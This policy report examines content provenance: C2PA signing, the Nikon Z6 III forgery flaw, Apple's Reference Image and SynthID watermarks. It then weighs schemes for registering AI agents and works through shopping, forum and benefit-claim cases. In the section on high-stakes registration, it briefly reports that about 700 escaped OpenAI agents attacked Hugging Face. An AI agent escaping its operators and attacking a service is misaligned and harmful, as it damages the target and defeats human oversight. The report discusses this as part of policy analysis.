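The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), another Linux Foundation project, writes an open standard called Content Credentials. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a seller of image-verification tools, founded the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's *News*. The standard lets cameras, editing programs and AI image generators attach a signed record of a picture's history to the file. C2PA also keeps a list of the certificate authorities that may vouch for signers, much like a browser's root store, but it has to rely on social networks and other companies to apply that list.

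### One photograph, from the camera to the reader

Suppose a photographer named Leila takes a picture of a flooded street for a newspaper:

1. Her camera holds a private key and a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list.
2. When she presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the picture, puts it in a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record. It needs no internet connection for this, according to C2PA's *FAQs*.
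3. An editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the picture. The old hash no longer matches, so the editing program adds a second record. This one lists the changes, refers back to the camera's version and carries the program's own signature.
4. The newspaper posts the picture on a social network. The network's software computes the hash again, compares it with the signed one and traces the signer's certificate back to C2PA's list.
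5. If everything matches, the network can show a label that readers open to see the history. A reader can also upload the file to a website called Verify, which displays the certificate's owner and the time of signing, as Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains. The initiative is a group that promotes the standard.

Unless the newspaper also supplies Leila's original file, a reader can't check the first half of that history and must trust the editing program's report that the camera's signature was valid. Apple (2026), which has built a rival system, objects that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can spoil the result without the viewer noticing.

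A valid record also doesn't show that the flood happened, because the camera would sign a photograph of a film set or a computer screen too.

### When a platform drops the record

Many sites shrink and re-encode the pictures that people upload, and often lose the provenance record. C2PA addresses this by linking the record to the picture itself, through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of how the picture looks. A program can then use the link to find a copy of the record, if someone has stored one and the site checks for it.

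A missing provenance record proves nothing about whether a picture is genuine, because the picture may come from an old camera, a photographer who switched the feature off, or a site that stripped the record.

Suppose half the pictures a newsroom receives are genuine, 5% of the genuine ones have a record, and the fakes never do. A picture without a record then has a 49% chance of being genuine (0.95 / 1.95), so the newsroom learns almost nothing from the missing record. If 90% of genuine pictures had records, the chance would drop to 9% (0.10 / 1.10). Editors would then have good reason to distrust pictures without records, including the 9% that were genuine. Critics feared the same ratchet from PACT's tokens. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, also warns that a missing record can lower trust in a picture.

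### Who can stop a genuine picture from counting

| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA's steering committee | Which products and certificate authorities qualify | Nobody outside C2PA |
| Certificate authorities on the list | What a certificate costs, and whether to issue it | Nobody, but an applicant can try another authority |
| Makers of cameras and software | Which models sign, and what the record contains | Nobody, but a photographer can buy another brand |
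| Platforms | Whether to keep the record, check it and show the result | Lawmakers, in California from 2027 |

C2PA has three membership tiers. Organisations join the steering committee by invitation and the general tier by application, while the contributor tier is open (C2PA, 2025). C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven steering members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. At least seven of them offer tools that generate or alter pictures with AI. The BBC is the only news organisation and Sony the only major maker of professional cameras. Nikon, Canon, the Associated Press and the human rights group WITNESS are general members, which may join working groups but have no vote on the steering committee. Apple is not a member. The chair, Clement Wolf, is a director in Google's Trust & Safety division, according to ITIF's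 *Clement Wolf*.

The July 2025 version of the coalition's Joint Development Foundation charter required approval from three-quarters of the active steering members when they couldn't reach consensus. If all eleven are active, a decision needs nine votes. The seven AI companies would therefore need two other members to pass a change, and the BBC and Sony would need one more to block it. Anyone who disagrees with a decision may appeal to the chair and the same committee. Judged by seat count, the makers of AI images have the most influence over how platforms label those images, and they have a commercial reason to prefer discreet labels.

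The committee also governs the conformance programme, which approves the products that sign records, the products that check them, and the certificate authorities. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents, and answer questions from staff. Approved products get one of two assurance levels, which is recorded in the certificate. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that in the first phase applicants only asserted that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Certificate authorities for websites have to pass outside audits, but those audits missed eMudhra's weak keys.

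The programme's official list replaced an interim one, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Certificates on the old list keep working until they expire, and pictures signed with them before then remain valid under the older rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation, the Verify site still uses the frozen list, so the best-known checking tool may not recognise a newly approved signer.

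None of this shows a reader that the flood picture came from a particular newspaper. Quinn (2025), of the news standards body IPTC, explains that C2PA removed the identity of people and organisations from its core standard in January 2024. IPTC now keeps its own list of verified publishers, which includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List*). C2PA lets checking tools recognise extra lists like this one but doesn't require them to, so even when a newspaper has signed its photo correctly, a platform can recognise the approved camera without identifying the newspaper.

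Platforms have so far used the standard mainly for AI content. TikTok had labelled more than three billion items as AI-generated by July 2026, using Content Credentials, watermarks and users' declarations (C2PA (2026)).

### The Nikon Z6 III, 2025

On 27 August 2025 Nikon began offering signed photographs on its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations. Adam Horshack, a reader of the website Nikon Rumors, broke the service about a week later. He noticed that the camera could blend a new exposure with an image file already on its memory card and sign the result as its own photograph, even if the file came from a camera with no signing function (Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025)). Horshack first got a signature for a photograph of a screenshot and later for an exact copy of an AI-generated picture.

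Nikon confirmed "an issue" in its Authenticity Service and suspended the service in a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). In a second notice, Nikon told users that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports.

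Neither the suspension nor the revocation stopped the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only kept new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one went on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate, and a forger had no reason to connect. Online checking tools also kept accepting the pictures after the revocation, because they weren't using the code in C2PA's software kit that checks whether a certificate has been revoked. Heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* points out that website certificates have a working revocation system and that Nikon had no equivalent.

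Honest photographers lost valid credentials too. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes Nikon's notice that pictures users had already taken would no longer have valid credentials. Nikon could hardly have avoided this, because C2PA's timestamps can show that a camera signed a picture before the revocation, but Horshack's forgeries also dated from before it. A tool that checked for revocation would reject both the forgeries and every genuine Z6 III picture, while a tool that didn't check would accept them all.

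The cryptography had worked as intended. The fault was in an ordinary camera feature that nobody had connected with signing, and reviewers reading an applicant's documents would probably have missed it. A newer and more highly rated product could also be made to sign fakes. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed this for Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds C2PA's top assurance level.

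### Apple's separate system

Apple announced its alternative, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The camera's sensor signs the raw data before the phone's software handles it, so a user can't substitute an old file, as Horshack did. If the photographer later wants a verifiable picture, the phone sends this signed data, the "negative", to Apple's servers. They check the signature, do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result with a signature that is the same for every user.

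Apple also brackets the time of capture. The phone fetches a signed timestamp about every 15 minutes. The last one before the shot sets the earliest possible time, and a second one after the shot sets the latest.

Because the phones share a signature, an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Apple says it can cancel fraudulent pictures without exposing the photographer, so all the other users need not lose their records because of one forger, the way Nikon's users did.

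Apple, however, makes the camera, certifies its key, develops the picture, signs it and decides whether to cancel the signature. If the signature on a genuine picture is cancelled by mistake, the photographer has to persuade Apple of the error. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the system serious engineering but notes that one of its fraud checks is an AI model whose workings Apple keeps private. Gregory, who works at WITNESS, accepts the secrecy because publishing the model would help attackers. But Apple's paper leaves open whether the check catches photographs of screens, which are an old trick. Developers also raised this problem, and objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud (InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026)).

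### Watermarks that only their maker can read

A watermark instead marks what AI has made. Google's SynthID changes a picture in ways too slight to see, and a matching detector recognises the pattern. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which destroys an attached record, but it holds much less information than the record. OpenAI now uses both watermarks and attached records for its images, according to InfoQ (2026). By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and SynthID's adopters included Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs (PPC Land).

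Access to the detector has widened since 2025, when Google opened it to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers (Google's *SynthID Detector*). Anyone with a Google account can now upload a picture, video or sound file to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. The result covers content from Google's own models (Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*), so a picture from OpenAI may need OpenAI's separate checking page. Journalists who verify content can use a special dashboard, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). In May, companies that wanted to build the check into their own software had to register with Google for early access.

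Anyone can check a C2PA signature with free software, but for pictures with a SynthID watermark, Google trains the models, applies the mark and runs the test. Google could limit the number of checks, start charging or change how sure the detector must be before it reports a match, and outsiders would struggle to measure the effect. It has a security reason for keeping control, since a forger with unlimited private use of the detector could keep altering a picture until the mark was no longer detected. The EBU reports that people already offer tools they claim can remove the watermark. Google has published the code for its text watermark, however, so it does not treat secrecy as essential for every medium.

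An unmarked picture may still be fake. Suppose 60 of 100 AI-generated pictures come from companies that use SynthID, and the mark is still readable in 90% of those. The detector would find 54 and miss 46.

### Who can't sign

A reporter with an old phone has no approved signer. Nikon's service required registration with its cloud, and Nikon warned that the service might not be available in some countries. C2PA says its programme covers many kinds of device, including those that work offline, but it doesn't cover a phone whose maker never applied. An independent app can fill some of the gap. WITNESS and the Guardian Project built one, now called ProofMode, after people dismissed real footage from Syria as false.

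Provenance records can endanger some photographers by identifying them. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary maker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later anonymously sends reporters footage of a company's misconduct, and the file may identify her.

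C2PA responds that its core standard doesn't attribute content to people and that software can remove or encrypt sensitive fields. But the World Privacy Forum points out that products built on the standard may override this guidance, and C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that people could lose control of personal information. The filmmaker's safest option is to remove the record, but that leaves her footage unsigned, and editors may learn to distrust such footage.

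Open-source tools face a different obstacle. C2PA charges no licence fee and doesn't require membership, but the authorities on its list are allowed to issue working certificates only to approved products, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from SSL, one of those authorities. A volunteer project would have to sign the legal agreement, document its security and pay whatever price the authority sets. It would also have to keep the signing key away from its own users, since anyone can modify an open-source program and could use the key to sign false records. The project could keep the key on a server, but somebody would have to fund the server. Without a certificate, the tool can still write records, but checking tools will report an unknown signer.

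### Laws that require marks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the accompanying code of practice as saying the marking rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Masnick reports that the marking rules led Anthropic to watermark text from its models. He objects that such a mark lumps a non-native speaker who used AI to polish a letter together with people who use it to deceive.

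California's AI Transparency Act spreads responsibility more widely, after a 2025 amendment known as AB 853:

| From | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Large providers of generative AI | Put hidden marks in the pictures, video and audio their systems make, offer a visible mark, and provide a free detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Find and show records that follow a widely adopted standard, and not knowingly strip them |
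| January 2027 | Sites that host downloadable AI models | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden mark naming the maker and device, switched on by default |

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a platform that strips records for 30 days would owe at least $150,000 (TechInformed). In the summer of 2026, legislators were considering SB 1000, a rewrite that would extend the act to all generative AI systems (California State Assembly), so companies should check the current text.

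The duty on platforms does the most to solve the problem of stripped records. It applies to formats adopted by "an established standards-setting body", a description that fits C2PA but may exclude Apple's system. Eleven invited companies' choices about a file format will therefore shape what Californian law requires. The law is less demanding about checking. A platform's notice has to name the device or AI system and state whether a digital signature exists (PolicyRisk). A platform that did only that could label Horshack's forgery a signed Nikon photograph.

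## Assigning the jobs: three worked cases

California will soon require large platforms to support a file format that a private coalition wrote. Some legal scholars and engineers want governments to go further and require owners of AI agents to register them. A state has to decide whether to require registration before it assigns the eight verification jobs, because whoever runs a compulsory register would have influence over every purchase, post and application an agent makes.

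### Four ways to register an agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the difficulty of finding out which AI system caused a harm, since agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish when a task ends. It proposes the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list each company's owners and the public keys its agents use. When Ana's agent ordered a kettle, the shop would check the agent's signature against the registry, which could also show that this agent may commit its company to at most $10,000 before a certain date.

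Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to make this compulsory for agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to ask for its credentials, and a money launderer has a reason not to ask. Their law would therefore require owners to register and businesses to check, perhaps with shared liability for businesses that didn't. A lighter version would apply only to fields such as finance, health care and driving.

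The plan's approach to privacy needs more work. Arbel and colleagues want the register to record ownership publicly, as land registers do, but they also want a shop to learn only the company's identity in ordinary dealings. These aims conflict because the shop could look up the owner in the register.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching the law to the agent itself. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an owner registers each AI system as a legal object that belongs to an identified person or company. The agent carries a contract that software can read, and a program checks each proposed action against it. The registry would build on countries' existing digital identity schemes, so people whom a scheme such as Aadhaar or Ndaga Muntu has failed to enrol could not easily register an agent.

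Blycha co-founded Stirling & Rose, an Australian law firm that specialises in new technology. A rule that every agent needs a machine-readable contract would bring such firms a lot of work. The team lists how the registry would be governed among the plan's open questions.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a voluntary scheme that 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators worked on at a workshop in August 2026. An owner registers an agent with a private third party and receives a code that works like a licence plate. The code reveals little by itself, but the registry can trace it to a person or company. A shop may ignore the code, confirm only that it exists, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as the model it runs on and what its owner has authorised. A neutral party holds the sensitive data in escrow and releases it through legal process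 if the agent does harm.

This scheme needs no new law and doesn't affect small purchases. But if a shop ignores the codes, a victim has nothing to trace, which is the gap Arbel and colleagues predict. The escrow holder would also keep a file linking agents to their owners, and thieves would want it.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) borrows the structure of the domain name system. A governance authority sets policy, a single registry operator keeps the master record, and competing registrars enrol agents. At the strongest levels, each identity needs its own physical security device, so a manufacturer that wanted 300 identities would have to buy 300 devices, which would cost $15,000 at $50 each. Agents that exist only as software can join at a lower, clearly labelled level.

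Nobody in Drake's system may revoke an identity, and an agent whose registrar fails can move to another. This protects honest agents from a hostile registry, but it leaves each website to deal with dishonest agents itself. The single operator resembles AFRINIC, except that the governance authority could replace it using records held in escrow. Drake works at 1id.com, which also implements the system. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted.

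Company registers and domain sellers charge the owner, which is the best guide to who would pay for these schemes:

| Proposal | Who would probably pay | Who could refuse an agent | An unregistered agent run from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry of AI-run companies (Arbel and colleagues) | Owners, through filing fees; businesses, for the checks | The state, and every business with a duty to check | Businesses in the country must turn it away, wherever it runs |
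| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | Owners, who also need the contracts | The registry, and organisations that admit only registered agents | Organisations shut it out, and its owner may lack an ID that the registry accepts |
| Voluntary profiles (Hadfield and colleagues) | Owners or agent providers | Each shop or website, for itself | Each shop or website decides whether to deal with it |
| Domain-style registry (Drake) | Owners, through registrars | A registrar, though others compete; each website | It can join the same global registry, or take its chances at each website |

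### Laws and bills by December 2026

The closest thing to a compulsory register is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July and that is now with the commerce committee. It would let people send their own agents to large online platforms on the same terms as themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* gives the example of an Amazon customer who picks an agent to manage her purchases there. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

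The US Senate's June discussion draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. A provider could register by vouching for itself, and the FTC or an independent certifier would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform.

A platform could turn away an unregistered agent. If it refused a registered one on security grounds, it would have to give its reasons, allow the provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and file a public report. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could overturn an arbitrary refusal. Agent providers have no such outside appeal against Cloudflare or the Agent Name Service. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill as introduced keeps registration, certification and review of refusals, but does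 not settle who bears the loss when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

The bill would require too much of Ana and still leave a way around it. The June draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so Ana would have to register with a federal agency before sending an agent from her laptop to Amazon's website. An agent that controls her browser and looks like her to the website could avoid the system, because the bill covers only a separate entrance for agents.

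Estonia's bill on agent codes, which would let each person register one agent, is also waiting for a parliamentary vote. In China, a national standard from June 2026 sets out one identity system for all AI agents, including how to create their codes (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). State television promoted it as a way for companies to cut development costs, which suggests it is more a technical framework than a legal duty. In November, 20 Chinese organisations led by a state research institute signed a voluntary pact that includes verification systems for agents (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*).

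Several other measures address related issues. Hadfield and colleagues mention bills in Argentina and Delaware that would create a legal form for AI-run companies. A bill in the US House of Representatives seeks standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down agents inside government and company networks (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026)). California has enacted a law creating a register, but for auditors. From 2029, only registered people may carry out the AI audits that state law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

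### Register owners only where the stakes are high

Licence plates work because police can see when a car doesn't have one, but a website cannot tell that an agent is unregistered if the agent passes for a person. Arbel and colleagues also do not want to put new identity checks on people. A general duty would therefore fall mainly on honest agents, unless businesses began asking every visitor to prove they were human.

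Registration would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried it out, and escaped agents have no reason to present a credential.

The case for mandatory registration is much stronger where a business already has to know its customer, or where one bad customer could do enormous damage. Hadfield and colleagues give opening a bank account, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials as examples. A state can place the duty on the bank or the chip company, which its courts can reach even if the agent runs from abroad. It should accept several registries and let owners who are refused registration appeal to an outside body. Everywhere else, the state should leave registration voluntary for now. None of the three cases below needs a general register.

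### A shopping agent with $200 to spend

Ana lets her agent spend up to $200 on household goods this week.

| Job | Who should hold it, and why | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The IETF for signatures, because anyone can take part; card networks for payment messages, because they carry the payments | The current drafts, which companies already use |
| Checking identity | Ana's bank, which has already checked her | Another bank |
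| Issuing | The bank, which can cap the loss, signs the $200 limit; the agent provider signs its own requests | Ana pays at the checkout herself |
| Keeping the registry | Each agent provider, for its own keys; the shop combines two published lists of providers, so that neither can shut one out | Saved copies of the lists |
| Checking at the door | The company that carries the shop's traffic, because it is fast | Open-source code on the shop's own server |
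| Auditing | A consumer protection agency, which can demand refusal rates | A consumer group that places test orders |
| Removing offenders | The bank cancels the permission and each shop blocks for itself, so one mistake doesn't spread | The card network, which can decline payments |
| Hearing appeals | The card network for Ana's disputes; the consumer agency for agent providers | The courts |

The $200 limit works only if somebody adds up the orders. Suppose a faulty agent places a $200 order at each of ten shops in the same minute. Every shop sees a valid permission for $200, but the total is $2,000. Only the bank can see all ten orders, so each shop should get the bank's approval before it sends the goods, as it does for an ordinary card payment.

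The company that carries the traffic is the most likely to be captured, and a rule change that raises refusals for rival agents but not for its own would be a sign of this. People who run their own agents are the most likely to be excluded, because default settings suit large providers. A consumer agency can expose this by having a famous agent and an obscure one place the same order with the same card. The most likely security failure is a stolen provider key, which would show up as a burst of correctly signed orders that match no permission at any bank.

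The shop can replace its traffic company, and Ana can change banks. Neither can realistically replace the card networks, so regulators and courts would have to deal with a network that abused its position. Chan makes a similar point about banking, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges.

### A forum that admits only real people

Suppose a town's residents run a 5,000-member discussion forum through an elected association. They want every account to belong to a different person, but members use pseudonyms. The country has a digital ID that can prove this without revealing anyone's name.

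| Job | Who should hold it, and why | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The World Wide Web Consortium, an open standards body, because issuers of every kind can use its credential format | The issuers' own published formats |
| Checking identity | A regulated private company and the national ID, because some members will distrust one of them | Two members who vouch for a newcomer in person |
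| Issuing | The same two issuers, since a signer should know the facts | The association, for people whom members vouch for |
| Keeping the registry | The association, which lists the issuers it accepts and answers to members | A saved copy of the list and the issuers' keys |
| Checking at the door | The forum's own software, so that no outside company learns who visits | Moderators, who admit people by hand |
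| Auditing | The data protection authority, which can demand an issuer's records | University researchers with volunteers |
| Removing offenders | Moderators for accounts, because they see the posts; a members' vote for issuers | The association's board, in an emergency |
| Hearing appeals | Members who are not moderators; the data protection authority for an issuer's refusals | The courts |

Somebody with personhood credentials from both issuers could open two accounts, but this is a small drawback of letting members choose between issuers. Limits on vouching would slow abuse. If each member may vouch once a year and a newcomer needs two vouchers, a company that wanted 300 accounts within a year would have to persuade 600 of the 5,000 members.

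Members could still post an agent's text from their own accounts, and moderators would have to notice these posts. Chan notes that a review site could spot an unusual number of reviews from the same few IDs, and a forum could use the same method.

The private issuer might start with a low price and raise it once most members depend on it. The association should track the share of newcomers who arrive through each issuer, and act well before one issuer's share reaches 90%. Recent immigrants are most likely to have neither credential. If many of them start enrolling and give up, and few newcomers use the vouching route, the forum is probably excluding people even though it refuses no one. Members might also rent out their credentials, which would show up as a group of new accounts from one issuer posting about the same subject at the same hours.

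Members can drop an issuer by voting to change one setting. Replacing the association would be harder. If members moved to a new forum, everyone would have to enrol again, because the credentials give each site a different number.

### A benefit claim without a smartphone

Joseph is 71, with a basic phone and no email address. He wants to claim a heating allowance of $100 a month, and a volunteer at his library offers to use the library's AI agent to prepare the claim.

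| Job | Who should hold it, and why | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The benefits ministry, because it decides what the law requires; it tests the questions with charities first | A paper form |
| Checking identity | A clerk who meets Joseph, since he has no device to show | A named official who signs for him |
| Issuing | The benefits office, which prints a code that lets the library file this one claim within 60 days | A clerk, who files the claim |
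| Keeping the registry | The benefits office, which must know which organisations may act for claimants | The official registers of charities and public bodies |
| Checking at the door | The office's own website, because a commercial default could block the agent | The counter and the telephone line |
| Auditing | The national audit office, because it is independent of the ministry | An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints |
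| Removing offenders | The benefits office, which may suspend a helper but must keep its open claims alive | A court order |
| Hearing appeals | An independent tribunal, which can order payment | The higher courts |

The government holds most of the jobs because only it can grant the allowance, and because a private verifier would earn little from serving Joseph. Chan's case for private provision explicitly leaves unequal digital access aside. The library's agent should sign in under the library's identity, as an Estonian accountant signs in under their own when acting for a client, so that the record shows who prepared the claim. The volunteer should also read the finished form aloud to Joseph before he signs it, since he can't check it on a screen.

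A ministry under pressure to save money may come to treat refused claims as a success. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt demands to welfare recipients, as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. The sign of this kind of capture is that the ministry announces savings without having traced a sample of the refused claimants to find out whether they qualified.

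The most serious risk is that Joseph is excluded, and this is also the easiest to miss because he may stop trying. The audit office should count people who fail repeatedly, since a low failure rate can hide them, and compare how many people receive a code with how many get a decision. The most likely security failure is a dishonest helper. Several claims that pay into one bank account would reveal one, and the office can limit the damage by paying into the account it already has on file until Joseph confirms a change by letter or in person.

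The benefits office can replace the library within a day, but Joseph has no alternative to the benefits office, and only ministers, parliament or the courts can change how it works. The paper form and the counter therefore have to remain available even when the agent works well.

### How the stakes change the answer

A check is worth having when p × L is greater than f + q × H. Here p is the chance that a request is bad and the check would stop it, L is the loss it would cause, f is the cost of running the check, q is the chance of refusing an honest request, and H is the harm caused by that refusal.

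Suppose an extra check on shopping agents, on top of the usual card payment, costs 10 cents per order. It stops one bad order in 1,000 and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones, and each wrong refusal costs the agent's owner about $5 worth of time buying the item themselves. The check then costs an average of 15 cents per order, including 5 cents for wrong refusals, so it pays for itself on orders above $150. It would waste money on a $40 kettle, where it prevents an average loss of 4 cents, but would just pay for itself on a $200 order, where it prevents an average loss of 20 cents.

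The result is different for Joseph's claim. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and each false claim costs the state $600 before anyone notices. The check costs $2, catches every false claim, and wrongly refuses 2% of honest claimants. If a refused claimant loses the whole $600, the check saves $6 per claim and costs about $14. If a clerk can correct the mistake and the claimant loses only the cost of a second trip, say $30, the check costs about $2.60 per claim. With these figures, the check is worth running only if claimants have that fallback. The figures are illustrative, and they treat a dollar as equally important to Joseph and to the state, which understates the harm to him.

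| What the agent wants to do | A sensible check |
|---|---|
| Read a public page | None |
| Buy a $40 kettle | An ordinary card payment |
| Spend up to $200 | A limit that the bank signs, and the agent provider's signature |
| Order $20,000 of steel | A verified company, a named manager, and a call to a number the supplier already had |
| Open a bank account or rent AI chips | A registered owner whom the courts can reach |

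The right setup for the forum also depends on its use. A gardening chat needs only a limit on how fast each account can post, but if the association used forum accounts for a binding vote, it should accept credentials from only one issuer and let people without that credential vote on paper.

### Where no check is better

The benefits office should let any agent, signed or unsigned, read its page on who qualifies for the heating allowance. Hadfield and colleagues note a similar distinction for people, who need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Serving the page costs a fraction of a cent, so even a perfect check would save less than it cost to run. A wrong refusal might keep the volunteer from learning that Joseph is entitled to $1,200 a year. A check could also create a record of who had asked about disability or debt, which the office doesn't need and could leak.

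The office still has to protect the page from floods of requests. It can limit how many requests each network address makes per minute and serve a stored copy during busy periods, and neither measure requires anyone's identity. It should also switch off any default setting that blocks agents, then send an unsigned agent to the page every month to check that it still gets through.
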